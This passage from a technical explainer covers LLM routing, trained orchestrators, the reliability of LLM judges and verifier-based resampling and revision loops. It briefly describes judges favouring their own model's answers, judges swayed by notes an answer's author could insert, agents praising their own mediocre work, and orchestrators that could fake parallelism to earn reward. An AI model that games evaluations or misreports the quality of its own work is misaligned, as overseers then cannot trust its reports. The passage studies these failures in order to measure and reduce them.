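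Automatic model switching based on difficulty lasted about a year on the main individual plans. OpenAI removed it for Free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, in December 2025. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, gives cost as the reason, while The Decoder suggested that most users didn't want to wait for a reasoning model. Both reasons could be true, since reasoning models are slower and use more computation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company moved the automatic option into a settings menu in March 2026 and retired it for Plus and Pro subscribers on September 14, 2026. Those subscribers now choose how much reasoning they want, although ChatGPT can still switch models for safety.

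In September, OpenAI decided to let its subscribers make this choice themselves, even though it had an enormous amount of user feedback. It gave no reason for the change, so the change isn't good evidence that the router chose badly.

### When a model in the pool changes

A router's predictions describe the models as they were when the developers collected the training data. In the earlier example, suppose an update raises the cheap model's chance of a correct answer from 80% to 88%. With a price weight of 0.005, it now scores 0.875, above the strong model's 0.82. A router that still uses the old estimate will keep choosing the more expensive strong model. If an update instead makes the cheap model worse, the router will keep sending requests that the cheap model can no longer handle.

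OpenAI reversed one of its own routes for this reason. It had been sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update that made GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, as good as the reasoning models at these conversations. OpenAI then began routing them to Instant, which could respond sooner.

A model can also change without getting a new name. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its answers at two settings, and unintentionally did the same at the "Extended" setting. It restored that setting on February 4. An outside router that had learned how the model performed at Extended would have had outdated estimates for several weeks.

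Developers can guard against this by regularly rerunning a fixed sample of requests through every model and comparing the results with the router's predictions. If the router uses kNN, they can then replace the old records without training a new network. A smaller sample is more practical for frequent checks, because rerunning just one model on all of Lu and colleagues' training questions would take 302,371 calls.

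### Orchestrators trained to call other models

Reinforcement learning can train an orchestrator to choose a series of models and tools during one task, reading the results as it goes. The orchestrator attempts many tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the decisions that led to high scores more likely. In the systems that *SwarmBench* (2026) calls agent swarms, the orchestrator also chooses a model and a set of tools for each subagent it creates.

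The reward has to cover more than the final answer, or the orchestrator could learn to call the most expensive model every time. *E³-Orch* (2026) combines three scores: how well the system does the task, how much it spends, and whether the plan is well formed and executable. Its training method tries several decisions from the same point in a task and compares their outcomes, which helps to show whether a particular decision was good. Training changes only the orchestrator, not the models it calls, so it can drift in the same way as a router if a provider later updates one of those models.

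NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* (2025) also trains a small orchestrator, rewarding it for good outcomes, efficiency and agreement with human preferences. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana AI's Conductor, a small model that writes subtasks for other models and decides how they work together. In such systems, calls to the orchestrator are cheap, but calls to the models it directs may not be. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on expensive models and could widen economic divides.

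Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5's agent swarm with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. An orchestrator rewarded only for using many subagents could start ten and leave nearly all the work to one. Moonshot counters this with a measure called "Critical Steps", based on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. If three subagents take 10 steps each at the same time, the chain is 10 steps long. If one takes 28 and the others take 1 each, the chain is 28 steps long, although the total is 30 in both cases. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the measure penalises this kind of false parallelism.

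The evidence on these systems comes largely from their developers. Sakana AI's researchers built the comparison systems for the Conductor and ran the tests themselves. Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. These figures are limits on the size of a run and don't show that a larger swarm gives better answers. According to the survey, Moonshot also hasn't published enough detail about the optimiser, training data and ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) for others to reproduce the K2.5 results. As with other teams of agents, a fair test would also include the strongest model in the pool working alone with the same budget.

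## How an evaluator reaches a verdict, and how often it is right

In a cascade, an evaluator decides which of the cheaper model's answers to keep, so the savings are worthwhile only if it rejects most of the wrong ones. Some evaluators do this far better than others. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the best judge picked the correct answer 96% of the time and the worst 65%.

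### Tests, proof checkers, reward models and judges

| Evaluator | Input | Computation | Output | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software test | A program and test inputs | Runs the program and compares the results with the expected ones | Pass or fail | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Proof checker | A theorem and a proof in a formal language | Checks that every step follows from the rules of logic | Valid or invalid | Whether the formal theorem matches what the person meant |
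| Reward model | A request and an answer | A trained network converts the text into a number | One score | Facts outside the text, and qualities its training data didn't reward |
| Judge | A request, one or more answers, and grading instructions | A language model reads the prompt and writes a verdict | A score, a choice, or pass or fail, often with reasons | Facts outside its prompt and training, and errors it can't recognise |

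Proof checkers and well-built tests give the same verdict every time, but only on the property they check. Code that adds up the prices in the chair order will always catch the missing €350 delivery charge, but it would pass an order for the wrong chairs if the sum were right.

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. If the model gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the standard training method treats the probability that a person prefers the first as

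1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3 has no fixed meaning. A reward model takes little compute to run, but it gives no reasons, and developers have to retrain it to change what it rewards, whereas they can change what a judge rewards by rewriting its instructions.

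### Ways to set up a judge

A judge can score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 10. This takes one call per answer, but the scores depend on the prompt. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an instruction to grade strictly lowered the average score from about 8.5 to about 5.5. A pass mark of 7 would have given very different results under the two prompts.

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. This avoids a shifting scale, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. Comparing every pair among ten systems also takes 45 calls per question, while scoring each system's answer takes 10.

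A rubric splits the verdict into separate criteria. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which code checks some criteria against a fixed answer and judges mark the others pass or fail. Each criterion has a weight, the weights add up to 100, and the work passes if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a set threshold. The weights need to be set carefully. If the correct total in the chair order is worth 25 points and the threshold is 70, a draft that gets only the total wrong scores 75 and still passes.

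Developers can also give the judge a reference answer, so that it compares the work with a known solution instead of solving the problem itself. This helps most when there is only one right answer. Looram and colleagues read their judges' explanations and found disagreements over correct solutions that used an approach the rubric didn't cover.

### How a consistent judge can be wrong

The simplest measure of a judge is agreement, the share of items on which its verdict matches a person's. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

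κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the person use each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Test-retest consistency measures whether a judge gives the same verdicts when rerun on the same items. To measure the effect of order, researchers show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the answer shown first.

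Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs one answer is clearly better, and the judge always picks it. The other 40 are close, and the judge always picks whichever answer comes first. The judge is right on all 60 clear pairs. People prefer the first answer in half of the close pairs, so the judge is right on 20 of those.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same verdict on a rerun | 100% |
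| Agreement with people | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 |
| Flip rate | 40% |
| Position bias | 0.20 |

The judge gives the same verdict on every rerun, so taking the majority of five runs would change nothing, but on the close pairs it is no more accurate than chance. Showing it each pair in both orders reveals the problem but takes twice as many calls. If the system counts a verdict that changes with the order as a tie, all 40 close pairs become ties and the judge picks the right winner in the other 60.

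### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models in March and April 2026. MT-Bench consists of 2,391 comparisons in which experts chose the conversational answer they preferred. JudgeBench has 350 pairs with labels for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. Six of the judges show how far the results can diverge:

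| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Test-retest, JudgeBench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.978 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.974 | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.878 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.915 | 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.979 | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.892 | 25% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3 8B were almost equally consistent from run to run, but Gemini was usually right and Qwen was often wrong. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Qwen's verdict on more than a third of the pairs. Since Qwen almost never changed its verdict on a rerun, the order must explain nearly all of those changes.

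Norman and colleagues call the combination of high test-retest consistency and position bias a "consistency-bias paradox" and report it for two judges on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest score of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. The exact size of these biases is doubtful. If every verdict names a winner, position bias can't be more than half the flip rate. Qwen's flip rate was 0.189, which would limit its bias to about 0.095. Ties may explain the mismatch, because a judge that declares many ties picks the first answer less than half the time even if it favours neither position. The flip rates are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

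The order of the answers seems to affect a judge's verdict less than it used to. Earlier studies found that swapping the answers changed the verdict in 25% to 50% of cases, while the average for these judges was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

The judges' ranking also depended on the benchmark. According to the paper's abstract, judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, though its full results show a move of 15. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. This is partly because the judges score so similarly on MT-Bench. All 21 kappas on that benchmark are between 0.376 and 0.511, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also measure different things, since an answer that people like may still be wrong. A team that needs a judge to catch errors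 should choose one by testing candidates on items with known errors.

The kappas on MT-Bench are much lower than the agreement rates. A judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, explains only part of the gap, because at their chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would produce a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement rate leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa probably includes them, so much of the gap may come from judges naming a winner where people saw none. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to the value the kappa formula gives.

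All these results come from one prompt per task, with the judges' private reasoning switched off or reduced where possible. Judges that reason first might do better. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a judge should report kappa, swap the order of answers, run the judge at least three times, and test it on both preferences and correctness.

### Length and other irrelevant cues

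Studies from 2023 found that judges favoured longer answers. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. They contrast this with variance of 20% to 40% in the 2023 literature. The current figures are far lower, but they measure something different, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bias has shrunk.

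A correlation also doesn't show what happens when the same answer gets longer. Xu and colleagues had a language model add a few explanatory phrases to answers without changing their meaning, which raised the scores of Llama 3.1 8B by about 0.16 points out of 10 on average. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Padding one of two summaries with redundant text raised the share of verdicts for it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Length probably matters little for the leading judges, but teams that use small judges to save money should test for its effect.

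Other cues had larger effects. Xu and colleagues varied only the presentation of answers to 4,500 questions, for instance by naming a different author or adding a note about earlier reviews. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score given by each of the seven judges, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues had much less effect. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points, and a note that most found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point.

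A person might reasonably treat other reviewers' opinions as evidence. But a system designed to produce an independent verdict has to keep notes about those opinions out of the judge's prompt, especially if the author of the answer could write them.

Xu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers compared the activations for the same answer with and without a cue and found that each type of cue shifted them in a characteristic direction. Adding this shift while the model processed an answer without the cue lowered the score as though the cue were there, and subtracting it while the model processed an answer with the cue returned the score almost to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

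This shows that the shift is enough to change a score, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove cues normally work through the shift. A simple predictor that used the activations could also tell which scores a cue would lower. Given one lowered and one unaffected score from benchmarks it hadn't trained on, it picked out the lowered one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. An operator could use such a predictor to send suspicious verdicts to a person, but only if the judge's activations are accessible, which rules out most commercial models.

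### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than they deserve. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models can recognise their own writing and favour it. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, so researchers need a way to hold quality fixed.

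One way to measure a judge's preference for its own model's answers is to test it only on answers known to be wrong. Suppose it accepts 30% of its own model's wrong answers and 15% of another model's. Differences in correctness can't explain this 15-point gap, but the judge's own model might make mistakes that are harder to spot. An unrelated judge can test this by grading the same answers. If it accepts 25% of the first model's answers and 15% of the second's, 10 points of the gap come from the answers themselves, and the remaining 5 are a better estimate of self-preference.

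Another way to test a judge for bias is to keep the text the same and change the name of its author. Tapwal and colleagues found that their judges often preferred summaries by language models to summaries by traditional software, but frequently because the language models' summaries were better. For most of their tests, they therefore had one model write two versions of the same summary, then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by traditional software.

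The results are hard to interpret. With a plain prompt, verdicts moved towards the summary that the true labels favoured. They did not move the other way when the researchers swapped the labels, though they should have if the judges were simply favouring a label. Xu and colleagues found a clearer effect with Llama 3.1 8B, which scored answers 0.38 points lower on average when a label attributed them to GPT-2, an old and weak model. Attributing them to GPT-4 made almost no difference.

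Changing labels can only show whether a judge reacts to a name. The judge could still favour its own style in unlabelled text, which matters more in most products because developers can easily remove the labels. Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution, though that judge may still make some of the same errors as the model it grades.

### Reasons written after the verdict

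Many judges explain their verdicts, but a judge may write a convincing explanation to fit a choice it has already made. Tapwal and colleagues showed judges two summaries with swapped labels, asked for a verdict, then revealed the true labels and asked again. With a plain prompt, the judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, even though the summaries had not changed. None of the test conditions simply repeated the question, so some reversals may be a reaction to being asked twice.

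In the researchers' "Proof-Before-Preference" method, the judge first writes notes on the summaries' accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the text that supports each note. It can't edit these notes later. It scores the summaries using only the notes, then ranks them by score. Reversals fell to between 5% and 22%.

With this method, the judges also declared ties on 82% to 94% of the unlabelled, near-identical pairs, compared with almost none under the plain prompt. Ties are the right answer for such pairs, but a judge that declared everything a tie would look just as stable. Testing the method on summaries of clearly different quality would show whether the judges can still tell good work from bad.

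Telling judges to consider the four criteria before deciding had mixed results. They declared a tie in about 71% to 84% of the near-identical pairs, but still changed their verdict in 76% to 82% of cases after seeing the true labels. They also became more sensitive to padding, which shifted their verdicts 9 to 14 percentage points towards the padded summary, compared with at most 2 points with fixed notes. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, asking for evidence before the verdict takes only a few extra calls and leaves quotations that a person can check.

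### Panels of judges

A panel sends the same work to several judges and takes the majority verdict. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 94% of the time. But real judges often make the same mistakes. If each judge is still right 80% of the time, but one cue misleads all five on the same 15% of items and their other errors are independent, the majority is right only about 85% of the time. Adding judges can't fix an error they all make, but models from different families may share fewer errors.

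Looram and colleagues had a panel of five large open models and a panel of five small ones judge the same work, most of it in science and mathematics. Each model voted pass or fail on every criterion in a rubric. The two panels reached the same majority verdict on 76% to 90% of criteria, depending on which model had done the work. The small models split three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the large ones.

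Most of these differences disappeared in the final scores. The two panels gave identical scores on between 70% and 87% of tasks, partly because each score combined several criteria, some of them graded by code. The small panel cost at most about 6% as much as the large one. It looks adequate for tracking average performance, but less so for identifying which part of a piece of work failed.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show which panel was right when the panels disagreed. A large model isn't always a good judge. Llama 3.3 70B, which was on the large panel, came 20th of 21 on JudgeBench. Even without human labels, split votes can identify cases to send to a stronger judge or a person.

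### Correcting a measured pass rate

A team that knows how often its judge makes mistakes can correct the pass rate it reports. The calculation needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. For an evaluator, these are 1 minus the false negative rate and 1 minus the false positive rate. The judge passes some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

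observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 62% of a system's answers. The true proportion of correct answers is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 54 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones.

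The corrected pass rate is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from answers that people have also graded. If people found only 20 wrong answers and the judge rejected 16, its true specificity could easily be 0.7 or 0.9 rather than the measured 0.8. The corrected pass rate would then be 53% or 65%. Errors grow larger with a weak judge, because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is then close to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one.

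The correction can also rank two systems wrongly. Suppose the judge passes 66% of a second system's answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, the corrected rate is also 66%, so the second system looks about 6 points better than the first. But if the second system's mistakes are more convincing and the judge catches only 65% of them, its true rate is (0.66 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.65 − 1) = 56%, about 4 points worse. Self-preference could have the same effect if the judge and the second system used the same model. To compare the systems fairly, the team needs human grades for answers from both.

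*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a method for cases with few human grades. It uses a small set of answers graded by both people and the judge, and a much larger set graded only by the judge. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the failure rate and the judge's two error rates that together make all these grades most probable. But with few human grades, the estimated error rates can be implausible.

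Shen and colleagues therefore restrict each error rate to a range that the human grades support. By default, this is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true value. If a judge rejected 16 of 20 wrong answers, the interval for its specificity would run from about 67% to 87%. The ranges narrow as people grade more answers. The restriction can bias the estimate slightly, but it reduces variation from sample to sample.

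In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of leading alternatives, a reduction of up to about 5% in the typical error. A second version groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates the judge's error rates separately for each group. It cut the mean squared error by more than 30% on the unsafe answers when human grades were scarce. These gains are modest, and smaller when a team has plenty of human grades. The method estimates the failure rate of one system at a time, so people still have to grade answers from every system in a comparison.

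The paper's formulas also show how much a judge can contribute. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and a true pass rate of 60%, the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's is about 0.5. In a large sample without the restriction, even an unlimited number of its verdicts would at most halve the variance of an estimate based on human grades alone, which a team could also achieve by having people grade twice as many answers.

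Choosing carefully which answers people grade can reduce the human grading needed to check a judge. The method in *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) first measures how well the judge's scores agree with those of other language models on the whole collection. It then draws 20 random subsets and sends people the one in which this agreement is closest to that of the whole collection. Across 15 datasets, estimates of the judge's agreement with people had 18.7% less error on average than with a single random subset, and the method needed about a third fewer human grades. These estimates help a team decide whether to trust a judge, but correcting a pass rate requires sensitivity and specificity, which the method doesn't estimate. It also works only if a subset with typical agreement between the judge and other models also has typical agreement between the judge and people.

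## Using verdicts to select and revise work

A system can sample several answers and keep one that an evaluator accepts, or it can send rejected work back to the main model for revision. The quality of the result depends on the evaluator's error rates and on how often the main model is right to begin with.

### The accuracy of accepted answers

Suppose the generator (the model that writes the answers) is right with probability *p* on each attempt. The evaluator accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability *pt*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The accuracy of accepted answers is therefore

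*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, if a generator is right 30% of the time, 0.27 / 0.34 = 79% of the answers the evaluator accepts are right. On harder tasks, where the same generator is right 5% of the time, that share falls to 0.045 / 0.14 = 32%, with *t* and *f* unchanged.

More sampling doesn't raise either figure, because every new attempt has the same chances as the last. It only makes it more likely that the evaluator accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that a system returns a right answer after up to *N* attempts:

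accuracy of accepted answers × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *s* is the probability that the evaluator accepts any one attempt, right or wrong. For the two cases above, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | *p* = 30%: at least one is right | *p* = 30%: system returns a right answer | *p* = 5%: at least one is right | *p* = 5%: system returns a right answer | *p* = 5%: system returns a wrong answer |
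|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 23% | 17% | 36% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 40% | 25% | 53% |
| 50 | 100% | 79% | 92% | 32% | 68% |

When the generator makes 50 attempts at a hard task, at least one is almost certainly correct, but the system still returns a wrong answer 68% of the time.

Accepting fewer wrong answers helps far more than accepting more right ones. At *p* = 5%, cutting *f* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 32% to 83%, while raising *t* from 0.9 to 1 raises it only to 34%. A proof checker has an *f* of zero, so every proof it accepts is valid and a system can keep sampling for as long as its compute allows. DeepSeek-Prover, for example, pairs a language model with a proof checker.

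Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this limit when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones given enough attempts. They used short Python tasks, with the original tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs worked. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

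Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could match GPT-4o's single-answer accuracy.

### Why later attempts are worse

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. When difficulty varies, the evaluator soon accepts an answer for most of the easy tasks. Later attempts then go mainly to the hard tasks, where a larger share of accepted answers is wrong.

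Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of tasks, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free.

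Stroebl and colleagues' experiments gave similar results. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested. When the harm is greater, the best limit can be zero, meaning nobody should use the model for the task. The decline was much slower for some models, including Code Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They tested only simple programming tasks, with models that are now old.

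### How many answers, and how strict a check?

Iyengar extends this work to mathematics, science questions and software repair, using public records of answers and verdicts. On one set of competition mathematics problems, 10,000 samples from Llama 3 8B included a correct answer for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote picked the correct answer only about 43% of the time.

A strict evaluator can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts to choose from. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent with one attempt per issue resolved 32.5%. When a language model kept only the patches it rated at least 50% likely to be right, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the filter rejected good patches and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy was no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

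Asking more judges helps only if it raises the ratio of *t*, the share of right answers accepted, to *f*, the share of wrong answers accepted. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with the majority of nine calls to judges drawn at random from a pool of eight. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the single judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, while the majority accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. The ratio fell slightly, so the extra calls did not help. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted more right answers and a quarter fewer wrong ones. This raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

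Because the best setup varies so much, Iyengar recommends first measuring the generator and evaluator on a small sample of tasks with known answers. On new tasks, a planning method that did this came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model" or "verify as much as possible", lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, though some rules matched the planner in other settings.

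### Mistakes that the evaluator shares

An evaluator's *f* depends on which generator's work it checks. A generator and a judge from the same model family have usually been trained on much of the same data. If both learned the same misconception from that data, the generator may write it and the judge may accept it. The judge's *f* is then higher for this generator than for one that makes different mistakes, and its verdict is less informative.

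Judges share errors. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges' errors had been independent, with the same average acceptance rate, the share would have been about 15%.

Generators' failures overlap too, even across developers. The rates at which Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B solved each problem in the competition set had a correlation of 0.80, and both models solved the same 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing answers from the two would have added about 5 points to the success rate, but it added 1.6. Part of this correlation comes from the difficulty of the problems. Two models can also give different wrong answers to the same problem, so one might still catch the other's mistake. Iyengar didn't compare same-family pairs with mixed ones,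 so we can't tell from these figures how much a shared family increases the overlap. They do suggest that a judge from another company will share many of the generator's weaknesses.

An evaluator can also miss a larger share of errors when the generator improves. On the Python tasks, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna 7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which was higher for weak models. Both results can be true. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accepted every right program, 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are harder to catch, so a team that upgrades its main model should measure its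 evaluator again.

An evaluator can avoid some shared mistakes if it has evidence that the generator lacked, such as the result of running the code.

### Revising instead of resampling

A revision loop sends the evaluator's criticism back to the generator until a draft passes or the loop reaches the maximum number of rounds. Resampling discards the whole rejected draft, so revision makes more sense when a draft is long and mostly good.

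Whether a round of revision helps depends on what happens to each kind of rejected draft. Let *g* be the share of rejected wrong drafts that the generator fixes, and *b* the share of rejected right drafts that it breaks. One round changes the share of right drafts by

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*g* − *p*(1 − *t*)*b*

The first term is the gain from repairing bad work and the second is the loss from damaging good work. Revision is most useful when the generator often fails at first but can fix a fault once the evaluator points it out. It helps little when nearly all first drafts are right.

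### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In 2026 Anthropic described a revision loop that builds whole applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. A planner expands the prompt into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on a written list of what the finished work must do. The list for one stage of a game-making tool had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The work fails if it falls below the threshold on any of several grading criteria, and the generator then receives a detailed list of faults.

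Prithvi Rajasekaran, the engineer who designed the system, separated the roles because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. In InfoQ's report on the system, he calls this separation "a strong lever". The separate evaluator was also too generous at first. It found real faults but judged them unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt. It took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable.

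He compared the full system with a single agent on the game-making tool, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's tool looked right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game with some rough physics. *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* (Phoenix, 2026) reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took 6 hours and cost $200.

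This comparison used one run of each setup, and the setups differed in more than the evaluator. The planner had expanded the request into 16 features, and the single agent never had a chance to spend $200. The evaluator's logs are better evidence of what it contributed. In a later test, the system built a music-production program with Opus 4.6 in about 4 hours for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and then that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything. It was of little help with the music because Claude can't hear.

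The newer model also needed less checking. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the separate stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator still caught faults in the most difficult parts, but Anthropic called it "unnecessary overhead" on work that the model could already do reliably.

Rajasekaran also used a loop of 5 to 15 rounds to design web pages, with runs of up to four hours. The evaluator's scores rose and then levelled off, and he often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. A harness should therefore save every version. Even the first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without the grading criteria. The generator had read the criteria too, so some of the improvement came from clearer instructions rather than from the loop.

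### When an evaluator rejects good work

Rajasekaran's main problem was a lenient evaluator, but a strict one causes trouble as well. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to decide whether each program met its written requirements, without running it. One prompt asked only for yes or no. A fuller prompt also told the model to explain any "no" and fix the code. The table shows results for HumanEval, one of three sets of tasks:

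| Judge | Correct programs rejected, yes/no prompt | Correct programs rejected, full prompt | Faulty programs accepted, yes/no prompt | Faulty programs accepted, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 17% | 6% |

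All five judges rejected more correct programs with the full prompt. One possible reason is that asking for a fix implies that the program has a fault. In 48% of 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections, the judges claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without an example of an input that would fail. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. They rarely objected to style.

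In a revision loop, wrongly rejecting correct programs can cancel out the benefit of fixing faulty ones. Suppose 80 of 100 programs are correct, and that revision fixes 30% of rejected faulty programs and breaks 10% of rejected correct ones. With GPT-4o's error rates on the yes/no prompt, the loop fixes about 6 programs and breaks 2. With its error rates on the full prompt, the loop still fixes about 6 but also breaks 6, and it sends 79 programs for revision instead of about 40. If the judge keeps rejecting a correct program, each new round could break it.

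Newer models may judge code better than these five. But with any model, a team can avoid much of the problem by letting the judge trigger a revision only if it supplies a test that the program fails. Jin and Chen propose a related safeguard that runs tests on both the original program and the judge's "fixed" version.

### Optimising for the score

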